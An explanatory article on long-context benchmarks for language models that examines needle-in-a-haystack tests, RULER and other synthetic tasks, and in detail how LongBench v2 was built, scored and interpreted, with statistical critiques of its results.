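# Long-context benchmarks for language models and the errors they reveal

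## What does a long-context benchmark measure?

A long-context benchmark is a standard set of tests in which a language model receives a long text, from a few thousand words to a few million, and a task that depends on it. The task may be to answer a question about a novel, write a summary or find a single sentence. Testers compare the model's output with a reference answer and report an average score, often separately for each length of text. *LongBench v2* by Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), a well-known example, has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words.

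Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. A model's context is all the text it receives for one task, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. Willison's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023) equated a window of 200,000 tokens with around 500 pages. The commercial and open models compared in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) had windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens.

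Usually only a small part of the context matters for the task. The evidence is the set of passages needed to answer the question, and everything else is a distractor. Distractors are troublesome when they resemble the evidence, as last year's version of the same financial report does. Retrieval means finding the evidence within the context. In external retrieval, a search tool selects passages from a larger collection, and the model sees only those. A harness is software that lets the model search, slice or run code over a text in several steps. External retrieval and harnesses both change how much of the work the model does in a single reading, so a score means little without a description of the set-up.

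The model may also answer a question about *Pride and Prejudice* correctly without drawing on the copy in its context, because its training data included many novels, encyclopedia articles and public reports. The wording of the request matters too. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers tell the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, tends to help when the answer depends on several passages.

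### Accepting a text and using it

A context window limits how much text a model can accept, but a model that accepts a million tokens may still answer as if the relevant page were missing. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap by testing 17 models on 13 artificial tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It set the pass mark at 85.6%, the average score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest at which it still passes.

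| Model | Claimed window | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7% | 94.4% | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5% | 66.6% | 64,000 |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1 million | 95.1% | 72.1% | 16,000 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | 82.3% | 65.0% | under 4,000 |

The pass mark is a convention, and a lower one would give longer effective lengths. Scores decline as texts get longer regardless of where the mark is set. Llama 3.1 70B lost 30 points between the shortest and the longest texts, all of which were within its claimed window. These models are now outdated, but *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 1,500 natural texts in English and Chinese, tested 46 models and again found effective lengths typically shorter than the claimed ones.

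### The needle in a haystack

The best-known long-context test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, is also one of the simplest. LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, a page in the manual of an evaluation toolkit, describes the procedure. The tester puts a random statement (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve the statement, then repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths. Kamradt used essays by the programmer Paul Graham as the haystack and a sentence about San Francisco as the needle.

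The results form a grid, with length along one side, depth along the other and a score in each cell. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4's scores at 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 15 depths. Most scores are 100%, but the longer contexts have a patch of much lower scores, some of them zero, where the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down. An average over the whole grid would have hidden that patch.

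A low score on this test did not always mean that the model had failed to find the needle. Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in 2023, scored 27% on the company's own version. According to Willison, it scored 98% when the prompt ended with the start of an answer, introducing the most relevant sentence in the context. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* attributed the failures to the model's tendency not to confirm a claim based on a single sentence that was clearly out of place, in this case one declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" that researchers had planted in a legal text. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (Machlab and Battle, 2024) reported needle tests on several models and concluded that their recall depended on the prompt.

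In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 found the needle at every position in contexts of up to 1 million tokens. It also acknowledged that few real tasks are so straightforward.

Much of the ease comes from how the test is built. The question typically repeats the needle's key words, so the model can find the needle by matching them. The needle also doesn't fit the surrounding text, and it is often a number. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, found numbers much easier to retrieve than other kinds of information. Some of the models they tested even did better at computing the age difference between two people than at the plain retrieval task underlying that calculation. The test is also "local", a term Jain and Velingker (2026) use in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context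 Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, meaning that the model can ignore the rest of the context once it has located the needle.

A model with a near-perfect score can do much worse when the test's design changes slightly. Hsieh and colleagues tested Yi-34B, which was almost faultless on the ordinary test, with a haystack made entirely of other needles of the same form. Its accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, somewhat beyond its claimed window of 200,000. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

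### From needles to novels

Some RULER tasks keep the needle format but make it harder. In the basic version, the context contains a line giving 12345 as the "special magic number" for the phrase "long-context", and the model must return that number. A harder version adds a line with a different number for "large-model", so the model must tell the two apart. Other versions attach several numbers to one phrase or ask about several phrases, and the model must return every number requested.

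Variable tracking, another RULER task, spreads a chain of assignments through filler text. One line sets X1 to 12345, a second sets X2 equal to X1, and a third sets X3 equal to X2. The model must name every variable with the value 12345. The correct answer is all three, although only one line contains the number.

In the word-counting tasks, the context is a long list of words, and the model has to name the most frequent ones. There is no needle to find, and Hsieh and colleagues saw failures that a needle test could not have produced. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English, instead of counting the words on the list. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output on one of these tasks was copied from the worked example in the prompt.

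How much of the context a task covers can affect accuracy even when the answer stays the same. Jain and Velingker gave models a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and asked for a run of consecutive strings that met certain conditions. They then asked for *all* such runs, although each list still contained just one. Most of the 2026 models they tested became considerably less accurate, presumably because they now had to rule out the rest of the list. Claude Opus was the exception and improved.

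Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. The context is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking an assistant for pieces of writing. In the version OpenAI released, two, four or eight of the requests are identical, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third poem about tapirs. The conversation also contains similar pieces, such as a short story about tapirs and a poem about frogs. Searching for "tapirs" is therefore not enough to find the right reply, and the model must also count the poems about tapirs.

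GraphWalks, which OpenAI released at the same time, fills the context with a network of one-way links between nodes. The model starts at one node and must list all the nodes a given number of steps away. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E. The nodes two steps from A are D and E. In the real task, the node names are strings of hexadecimal digits. The link B→D may come long before A→B, when nothing yet marks B as relevant, so one reading from start to finish is not enough. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7%. Chroma, a database company, pointed out in a 2025 report that a longer input also means a larger network to search. A falling score may therefore reflect the length of the text or the amount of work.

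Developers still use these two tests. In early 2026, Anthropic listed both under long context in a system card, the technical report on a new model. But developers' figures are hard to compare. When Stanford CRFM collected them in 2025, Google had used one version of MRCR and OpenAI another, and Meta had not specified which needle test it ran.

Other benchmarks start from documents that people wrote for their own purposes. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of LongBench v2, contains 21 datasets in English and Chinese that cover questions on one or several documents, summaries, learning from examples, code completion and a few synthetic tasks. In one dataset, the questions depend on two related Wikipedia paragraphs, and the model receives the full articles shuffled together with others added as distractors. In one of the synthetic tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched a summary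 to the right one of 30 passages 71% of the time, but when another task required it to count the distinct passages in a shuffled set with repeats, it was right 4.5% of the time.

In 2024, a group at Princeton University published HELMET, whose tasks are closer to applications than those of earlier benchmarks. In one task, the model must rank a large batch of passages by their relevance to a search query. LongBench v2 uses texts such as detective novels and asks the model to identify the culprit or the motive. In *LONGHARNESS BENCH*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) judge that both benchmarks mostly require a few relevant facts and a few steps of reasoning. They see little in either that makes a model change what it is looking for as it works.

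### Synthetic and natural texts

A program generates the contexts in RULER and GraphWalks, so the tester can present the same item at 8,000 or 128,000 tokens, with the evidence near the top or in the middle. The program records the right answer as it inserts the evidence, and it can draw new random numbers for every run, which the model cannot have memorised in training.

Natural documents give a benchmark's designers little control over where the evidence sits or whether the model has seen the document before. If a model fails on a question about a long contract, the cause may be the contract's length or the difficulty of the law. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled the position of the task, the surrounding text and the length together for reasoning tasks. Natural items also take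 a lot of work to produce, since somebody has to read the document and write a question with a defensible answer.

Natural texts have the advantage of being what people want models to work on. This would matter less if synthetic scores predicted performance on real work, but *HELMET* compared the two and concluded that needle tests and similar synthetic tasks do not do so reliably. *CoPE* (2026), a more recent paper on how models encode the position of words, supports this conclusion. It compared several encoding methods, and all were near-perfect on two of RULER's needle tasks at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, while their results on real-world tasks differed widely. On another synthetic task, a search for particular numbers, every method stayed at about 35% from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and a score that does not change with length is not much use as a measure of long-context ability.

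Artificial text is not necessarily to blame. Yang and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark from invented biographies, in which the evidence is hard to tell apart from hundreds of other biographies of the same kind. Its scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, but only 0.559 with those of RULER, the other synthetic benchmark. The comparison with HELMET covered only 12 models, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it suggests that a synthetic test can follow performance on realistic tasks fairly closely. Hsieh and colleagues warned that they could not check RULER's tasks against realistic ones, and recommended it as a convenient check on behaviour, not as a substitute for realistic tests.

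### Scoring the answers

The score also depends on how testers grade answers. Exact match, which compares the output with the reference string, suits tasks whose answer is a number or a name, but testers must still decide whether to give partial credit when there are several targets. A model that returns seven of eight needles gets most of the credit under RULER's scoring, which counts the share of targets present in the output, but none under the all-or-nothing rule of Yang and colleagues.

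For freer answers, the first LongBench relied on word overlap. Its main measure for questions was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the output):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "in March 1923". A model that answers "in March 1932" has the year wrong, but two of its three words match, so it scores 0.67. A model that answers "They finally signed it in March 1923" is correct, but only three of its seven words match, so precision is 3/7, recall is 1 and the score is 0.6, which is lower than the wrong answer's score.

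For summaries, Bai and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the reference summary, even if other words come between them. On summaries of US government reports averaging 8,734 words, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a window of 16,000 tokens scored 29.5. Llama 2 7B scored 27.3 with a window of 4,000 tokens, too small to hold a typical report. With a gap of only about two points, the scores are weak evidence of whether a model read the whole document. For code, the benchmark used edit similarity, which is higher when fewer changes are needed to turn the model's line into the reference line.

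A second language model can also judge the answers. It can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, and HELMET's developers used such judges for summaries and other long answers. Yang and colleagues avoided them because their verdicts can differ between runs. For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues rejected F1 and ROUGE as unreliable and model judges as expensive and possibly biased, and chose multiple choice instead. Scoring then only requires comparing one letter with another, but blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average, and the options themselves may help a model answer correctly without finding the evidence.

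## How was LongBench v2 built?

LongBench v2 is multiple choice, so grading is easy and most of the work is in writing the questions. Bai and colleagues, a group from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu, released it in December 2024 after collecting questions for more than two months. They wanted realistic texts and questions that an educated person could not answer quickly, even with a search function. In the welcome message on their website, they asked participants to "help humans build a moat against AI systems in long-context understanding".

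The developers recruited 97 annotators who held degrees from top universities or were studying for them. Most were 20 to 26 years old, and the most common subjects were computer science (29%), law (24%) and economics (22%). Each annotator could contribute at most 20 questions. The developers chose 24 of the annotators, based on subject and year of study, to review the others' work. These reviewers are the "human experts" whose scores appear next to those of the models.

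### Writing a question

Annotators first chose a task type and uploaded one or more English documents. For most task types, these were files they had read or used themselves, such as papers, textbooks or novels. The website converted the files to plain text and rejected texts that had fewer than 8,192 words or overlapped heavily with earlier submissions. The instructions advised against famous documents, because models might have seen them in training. Annotators who used one anyway had to ask about something obscure in it.

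Six of the 20 task types, covering 113 of the 503 questions, used existing research datasets instead. These datasets supplied the long tables, the chat histories and the records of AI agents playing games against each other, among other things. For questions on knowledge graphs (networks of facts about people, places and things), a program computed the correct answers, and the developers disguised the names so that a model could not answer from memory.

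The annotator then wrote a question with four options, marked the correct one and filled in a box with the evidence, quoting sentences from the text where possible. The guidelines asked for tempting wrong options and ruled out several kinds of question:

- questions that require counting more than about ten things, because most models do badly on them and the results say little about which model is better
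- questions about a single piece of information somewhere in the text, because current models find these easy
- questions that need a lot of professional knowledge, because a wrong answer could then come from ignorance of the field or from a poor reading of the text
- stilted questions whose only purpose is to be difficult
- questions that require looking at pictures

Another reason to avoid counting questions is that their answer keys are hard to check. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of another long-document benchmark, the auditors left roughly 95 counting and listing questions unchanged because they could not prove the key wrong, even though a capable system gave different answers. Bai and colleagues' suggestion to turn counting questions into listing questions would not have solved this problem.

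The ban on simple lookups affects the errors models make on LongBench v2. When a question draws on several passages, a model has more chances to miss evidence and more reasoning to do once it has found everything. A high rate of reasoning errors on this benchmark may therefore reflect the instructions to annotators as well as the models' weaknesses.

### Three models and a reviewer

Each new question first went to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Zhipu's GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash. All three had context windows of 128,000 tokens, and the software cut the middle out of any text that did not fit. A question passed if at least one model answered it incorrectly; otherwise, the annotator had to make it harder. Results usually appeared within a minute, so annotators could quickly revise a question and try again.

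A human reviewer then checked the question against a list of grounds for rejection. The list covered most of the banned types above, as well as questions that anyone familiar with a well-known document could answer without opening it. Next, the reviewer downloaded the original files, started a timer and tried to answer. Reviewers were encouraged to search within the files. If the reviewer chose the correct option within three minutes, the question was too easy and went back to its author. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could click "I don't know the answer".

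The reviewer saw the annotator's answer and evidence only after this, and then judged whether the answer was objective and fully correct. Reviewers rejected 4% of submissions as unsuitable, 7% as too easy and 4% because the answer was wrong. Annotators had five chances to revise a rejected question before the developers dropped it.

This procedure catches wrong answers less reliably than two independent readings would, because the reviewer reads the annotator's argument for the answer before judging whether the answer is right. For *LongBench Pro*, two annotators check each answer separately and an expert settles their disagreements. The annotators also check models' answers for anything correct that the answer key left out.

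Annotators earned 100 yuan (about $14) for each question that passed all the reviews and nothing for the rest. They received a bonus of 20 yuan for texts above 32,000 words, 40 yuan above 64,000 and 50 yuan above 128,000. They earned another 50 yuan if the question met the developers' definition of "hard", for a maximum of 200 yuan per question. Reviewers received 25 yuan per question however long they spent on it. Collecting the data cost about 100,000 yuan, or roughly 200 yuan for each question in the final set.

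The length bonus depended on the document's word count, regardless of how much of the text the question required. An annotator could earn it with a question about two chapters of a very long book. Padding was harder in tasks with several documents, where the rules required each question to depend on at least two documents and banned irrelevant ones.

### The six categories

Bai and colleagues sorted the questions into six categories. The table gives median lengths, so half of the texts in each category are longer.

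| Category | Questions | Median length in words | Texts and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | 175 | 51,000 | Papers, novels, contracts, financial and government reports; naming a culprit; putting plot events in order |
| Multi-document questions | 125 | 34,000 | Two or more papers, legal texts, reports or news articles |
| Long in-context learning | 81 | 71,000 | Using a manual, translating from a rare language with a vocabulary book, labelling new data from examples |
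| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | Questions on how a large body of code works |
| Long dialogue histories | 39 | 25,000 | Chats between a user and an assistant; records of AI agents playing games |
| Long structured data | 33 | 49,000 | Tables and knowledge graphs |

The median text in the benchmark has 54,000 words, but a few very long texts raise the average to 104,000. The developers label 180 questions short (under 32,000 words), 215 medium and 108 long (over 128,000 words). The correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters, although A is correct only 19% of the time and a model that always answered C would score 30%.

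The category labels are not always reliable. In the data that Bai and colleagues released, one question on a report about reforms of China's courts is labeled as financial, even though reviewers had instructions to reject such mismatches. One of the question's wrong options is also close to the correct one. The correct option is to use advanced information systems in handling cases, and the wrong one is to use technology to make office work more efficient.

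### A question about a code repository

*Recursive Language Models* (2025), a paper on a harness in which a model can hand parts of a text to further model calls, reproduces one of the code questions in full. The context is a repository of about 900,000 tokens for fine-tuning image generators. Among other things, it trains LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an image generator a new subject or style. The question asks which of four statements about the repository is right. In shortened form, they are:

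- A: The configuration file divides the work into processes such as "extract" and "generate", each with its own class in the code. The processes can therefore run in parallel, which saves time.
- B: The user prepares images in formats such as JPG or PNG, with text files that describe them, and can add trigger words. Training only works after the user has edited a configuration file to set the model path, the location of the images and the place to save the LoRA.
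- C: A built-in tool, which needs a model called Florence, can label the images. The repository also supports training on several graphics processors at once, and the user only has to set this in the configuration file.
- D: The user can work in a graphical interface or a terminal, with a configuration file in both cases. Generating images with a finished LoRA means running the file run.py with two particular parameters set, "assistant_lora_path" and "lora_path".

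The correct answer is B. Bai and colleagues list the question, options, answer, context and several labels in the published format, but not the annotator's evidence. Anyone who wants to know whether a model found the evidence has to identify it first.

The natural places to check option B are the set-up instructions and a sample configuration file, but a careful reader would also check the other three options. Option A depends on whether the program runs its processes at the same time, option C on how the training code handles several processors, and option D on which parameters run.py reads. Each of these three surrounds the doubtful claim with plausible details, so recognising a few correct file names is not enough. If the repository could not train on several processors, there might be no line of code showing this, and a reader would have to check every place where the feature could be.

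GPT-5, working in the harness, split the repository into parts, collected clues from each and chose B. But a programmer who had used similar tools might have picked B without opening the repository, since B describes an ordinary workflow and contains no surprising claims.

### What the filter lets through

At least one of the three screening models answered each question in the benchmark incorrectly, so their average accuracy on these questions during screening was at most two thirds. Only one of the three, GPT-4o-mini, appears in the paper's results. It scored 29.3%, and the screening accounts for part of that low score. A question can also pass screening because of a quirk of one model. Two of the three models came from the same company and may share weaknesses, and the accepted questions might be no harder than the rejected ones for a model with different training.

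The screening was weakest for the longest texts. A window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 95,000 words of English, so the models never saw the middle of the text for the 108 long questions. Even a simple question about a middle chapter would probably have passed, because three models guessing independently among four options would all be right only once in 64 attempts (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4). For these texts, the three-minute rule in the human review was the stricter test of difficulty.

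Questions with wrong answer keys can also pass this kind of screening. If all three models answer a question correctly but the annotator has marked the wrong option, the models appear to fail, and the question moves on as a difficult one instead of going back to the annotator as too easy. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* used the same effect to find faulty keys, searching among questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on, because errors concentrate there. In LongBench v2, the human reviewer had to catch the wrong keys.

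### Easy and hard questions

According to the paper, a question is hard if at least two of the three models got it wrong and the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes. By this rule, 311 questions are hard and the other 192 are easy. However, the project page by Bai and colleagues says the easy set contains only questions that people answered correctly within ten minutes. This conflicts with the paper's rule, which also counts a question as easy if at least two models answered it correctly but the reviewer did not.

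The reported human scores are 100% on easy questions and 25.1% on hard ones. The perfect score fits the project page's description, which makes it true by definition. The low score on hard questions is largely a result of sorting the questions this way. Reviewers answered 270 of all 503 questions correctly (53.7%). Subtracting the 192 easy questions leaves 78 correct answers among the 311 hard ones, or 25.1%. If the developers followed the paper's rule, all 78 took more than ten minutes, since a faster correct answer would have put the question in the easy set. The score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that the reviewers guessed.

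On multi-document academic questions, reviewers spent a median of only 6.1 minutes and answered 22% correctly. They earned a flat fee for each review, so they had little reason to keep reading for the full 15 minutes, although the developers made random checks and withheld payment from reviewers who repeatedly failed them. A question could therefore be labeled "hard" because one person chose a wrong option after six minutes. A second group of reviewers would probably do better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones, because the labels partly reflect chance in the first group's answers.

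The three-minute rule also lowers the human average, because it removes questions that reviewers answered correctly. The effect is probably no more than a few points, because reviewers rejected only 7% of submissions as too easy.

### Checking the answer key

As a final check, the developers examined a sample of 70 questions themselves. They counted an answer as wrong if it was ambiguous or open to dispute. They found 68 of the 70 fully correct and estimated an error rate of around 3%.

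Two errors are not much to base an estimate on. The usual shortcut for a 95% interval gives 2.9% plus or minus 3.9 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval works better for rare events. With an observed rate p in a sample of n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 2/70 and n = 70, this gives 0.8% to 9.8%. If the sample was random, the benchmark could plausibly contain from 4 to 49 faulty questions. A larger sample narrows the range. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark on British public health guidance, reviewed 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% were invalid, with an interval of 4.1% to 7.3%.

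The check may also have missed some errors. The developers judged each answer by the evidence the annotator had supplied, so an answer could look correct even if the annotator had overlooked a passage that contradicted that evidence. Even a few faulty questions matter in an error analysis, because the analysis would count a model's correct answer to one as a failure.

The developers also searched the web for the answers and could not find 67 of the 70 within 15 minutes. The same formula gives a range of 1.5% to 12% for the share of questions with findable answers. Few of the answers are probably online, but a model may still remember the document itself from training.

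### Size, language and length

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that 503 questions may be too few for stable results. For a model that scores 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points. The interval widens to about ±9 points for the 108 long questions and ±17 points for the 33 questions on structured data, so small differences between models in those groups mean very little.

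The benchmark is also only in English. The third limitation the developers mention is that length varies with the type of task. Code repositories have a median of 167,000 words and the records of game-playing agents only 13,000, so the long questions involve different tasks from the short ones. If a model does worse on long texts, the cause may be the length or the larger share of code. If it does equally well, easier tasks may be hiding an effect of length. The developers recommend comparing different models within the same length group, because they all answer the same questions.

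## What do LongBench v2 scores show, and where do models stand now?

Bai and colleagues tested 17 models for the launch of LongBench v2. GPT-4o scored highest among the models that answered directly, at 50.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 57.7%. Human experts scored 53.7%. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 39.4%, and small models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B scored about 30%.

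The developers concluded that longer reasoning helps on these questions. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 7.6 points, and o1-mini beat GPT-4o mini by 8.5. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of the downloadable models by 3.4 points on average, though Mistral Large 2 gained 7 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost about half a point. The o1 comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because the models differ in training as well as in how much they write, and the screening of the questions put GPT-4o mini at a disadvantage.

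### Guesses and sampling error

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

After correcting for random guessing, which would score 25%, o1-preview's score falls from 57.7% to (0.577 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 44%. GPT-4o's corrected score is 33%, and Llama 3.1 8B's falls from 30% to 7%. Llama 3.1 8B therefore has more than half of o1-preview's raw score but less than a sixth of its corrected score.

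The correction is rough because models don't guess at random. A model that can rule out an implausible option will do better than 25% on questions it cannot answer, and GPT-4o scored 33.1% without seeing any of the text. Tempting wrong options can push scores below 25%. Mistral Large 2 scored 19.5% on the medium-length questions when it answered directly, so the formula gives a negative value, −7%, for the share of answers it knew.

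The experts declined to answer 8% of the questions, all of which count as wrong in their 53.7% score. Random guessing would get a quarter of these right on average, which would raise the experts' score to 55.7% and cut o1-preview's lead from 4 points to 2.

Even o1-preview's 4-point lead over the experts could be due to chance. For accuracy p on n questions, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or ±4.3 points for o1-preview. Its interval runs from 53.4% to 62.0%, which includes the experts' score. This comparison is still too crude because the model and the experts answered the same questions. A better test uses only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong.

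The published scores set a minimum for the number of questions that only o1-preview or only the experts answered correctly. The experts answered all 192 easy questions correctly, and o1-preview missed about 64 of them. On the hard questions, o1-preview was right about 162 times and the experts 78 times, so the model must have solved at least 84 that the experts missed. That makes at least 148 disagreements, with o1-preview ahead by 20 questions overall. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the lead would have a standard deviation of about √148, or 12 questions, so a lead of up to 24 would be unsurprising. The launch results therefore don't establish that o1-preview was better than the experts, who also had only 15 minutes for documents that can take hours to read.

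Later models have a clearer lead over the experts. Bai and colleagues added new results to their website until July 2025. The highest score is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.3%, or 51% after the correction for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 48 more questions correctly than the experts did. The two can have disagreed on at most 300 questions, and even with 300 disagreements, chance would rarely produce a lead of more than 34.

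### Short, medium and long texts

LongBench v2 results include separate scores for short, medium and long texts, but the differences between these scores may not be due to length alone.

| | Window in tokens | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 128,000 | 53.3% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| o1-preview | 128,000 | 62.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128,000 | 62.2% | 54.4% | 59.3% |
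| MiniMax-Text-01 (chain of thought) | 4 million | 61.7% | 56.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 67.2% | 56.3% | 71.0% |
| Human experts | – | 47.2% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the long texts and worst on the medium ones, and the experts did worst on the short ones. Length alone is unlikely to explain either pattern, but the mix of tasks could. The benchmark has 50 questions on sets of academic papers, where the median text has 27,000 words, so at least half of these questions are in the short group. Experts answered 22% of them correctly. They answered 75% correctly on translation from a rare language, where the median text has 132,000 words, probably because they could search the vocabulary book for the words they needed.

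Comparing models within one group avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro led DeepSeek-R1 by about 12 points on the long texts, compared with 5 on the short texts and 2 on the medium ones. Gemini's larger window may be the reason, since none of the long texts fit in DeepSeek-R1's context, but the long group has only 108 questions, and the lead amounts to 13 of them. MiniMax-Text-01 has a window four times as large as Gemini's and did much worse than both.

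In the long group, o1-preview answered 58.1% of the questions correctly even though the software had cut the middle out of every text to fit the model's context window. For many of these questions, the remaining text must have been enough, or the model must have relied on the wording of the options or on what it already knew, so a high score on long texts does not prove that a model can read them.

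### Selected chunks instead of the full text

Bai and colleagues also tested whether external retrieval could replace reading the full text. They split each text into 512-token chunks and measured how similar each chunk was to the question and its four options. For this they used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The language model then received only the most similar chunks, in their original order. The number of chunks ranged from 4 to 256, or about 2,000 to 131,000 tokens.

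Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-Plus did better with about 32,000 tokens of selected chunks than with the full text in a 128,000-token window. Qwen2.5 gained 4.1 points, and neither model improved much with more chunks. GPT-4o did best with the largest selection, but still scored 0.6 points lower than with the full text. Bai and colleagues concluded that Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-Plus make poor use of contexts longer than 32,000 tokens.

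This explanation is plausible because a shorter context has fewer distractors, but the gain on the longest texts may have another cause. In the full-text runs, the software removed the middle of any text that exceeded the model's window. External retrieval could select chunks from the removed part, so some of the gain may come from evidence that the models did not receive in the full-text runs. The gain is also only about 21 questions, and the developers compared seven selection sizes with the full text.

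GPT-4o's result is weaker evidence about external retrieval than it seems. The median text is roughly 70,000 tokens long, and 256 chunks cover all of it. The chunks were in their original order, so for most questions GPT-4o received nearly the same input in both conditions and would be expected to score about the same. Its lower scores with smaller selections are more informative. Either the embedding model left out some of the evidence, or GPT-4o needed the surrounding text to interpret it.

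### Separating length from ability

*100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) criticises benchmarks built from real tasks, such as the first LongBench, on two grounds. Each item has a fixed length, so the results don't show the length at which a model starts to fail. The scores also mix long-context ability with baseline ability, which is how well the model would do without the long text. In the paper's own benchmark, testers can set the length, and the metric separates the two abilities.

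The simplest measure of this kind is the relative change from the baseline. If B is a model's score on short texts and S(L) its score at length L, the change is

(S(L) − B) / B

On RULER, Llama 3.1 70B and LWM 7B scored almost the same at 128,000 tokens, 66.6% and 65.0%. But at 4,000 tokens Llama had scored 96.5% and LWM 82.3%, so Llama lost 31% of its baseline and LWM 21%. By this measure, LWM copes better with length, although Llama still scores slightly higher. Somebody choosing a model for long contracts needs the raw score, while the relative change is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method has improved the handling of long texts or just made the model better at everything.

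Comparing scores on a multiple-choice test requires first subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn. A fall from 60% to 45% is then a fall from 35 points to 20, a loss of 43% rather than a quarter.

Even when a benchmark controls for length, other factors can affect its scores. Zhang and colleagues noted that 100-LongBench shuffles its documents. Shuffling reduces one source of bias, but the benchmark does not record where the evidence appears afterward.

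*LongBench Pro* keeps natural documents but gives every length the same mix of tasks. It covers 25 task types, two languages and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five items for each combination, or 250 items per length. The documents still differ from one length to the next, but a larger share of code questions can no longer explain a low score at 256,000 tokens.

To build the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model read each document and drafted questions with answers and explanations. Human annotators then chose, checked and corrected the drafts. In a later audit of 300 items, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct. The five drafting models were also among the 46 tested, and four of them took the top four places: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 73.4 points out of 100, GPT-5 with 72.6, Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 67.8. These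 four were among the strongest models of 2025 and would probably have led anyway, but questions that a model could have written itself may be easier for it to answer.

In 2025, most models still did worse as the texts got longer. The exception was the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dropped only slightly, from 74.5 points at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. MiniMax-Text-01 has a window of 4 million tokens but scored 45.0 overall, lower than most models with windows of 128,000.

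Gemini's scores depended more on how much of the document a question draws on than on the document's length. The benchmark labels a task "partial" if the evidence is mostly in one place and "full" if the model has to combine passages from across the document. Mainstream models scored 7 to 11 points lower on the full tasks. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since some of the paired tasks use different measures. For example, a model gets partial credit for an incomplete list when it names the members of one category, but its answer has to match exact strings when it reports the proportions of all the categories.

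Partial credit also inflates the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.8 points on the items labelled "extreme", but it answered only 10.7% of them completely correctly in at least one of three attempts. That percentage was bound to be low, because the label marks items that at most one of the five strongest models, including Gemini, answered correctly.

*LongBench Pro* also qualifies the finding that reasoning helps. Among models trained to reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 13.8 points when it did so and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 16.2. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no such training, gained 0.6 points when told to think step by step, and Llama 3.1 8B lost a point.

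### Scores in 2026

Recent results on LongBench v2 are scarce and hard to compare. In 2026, DeepSeek reported 51.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only for the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. That score can't be compared with those of finished models such as o1-preview.

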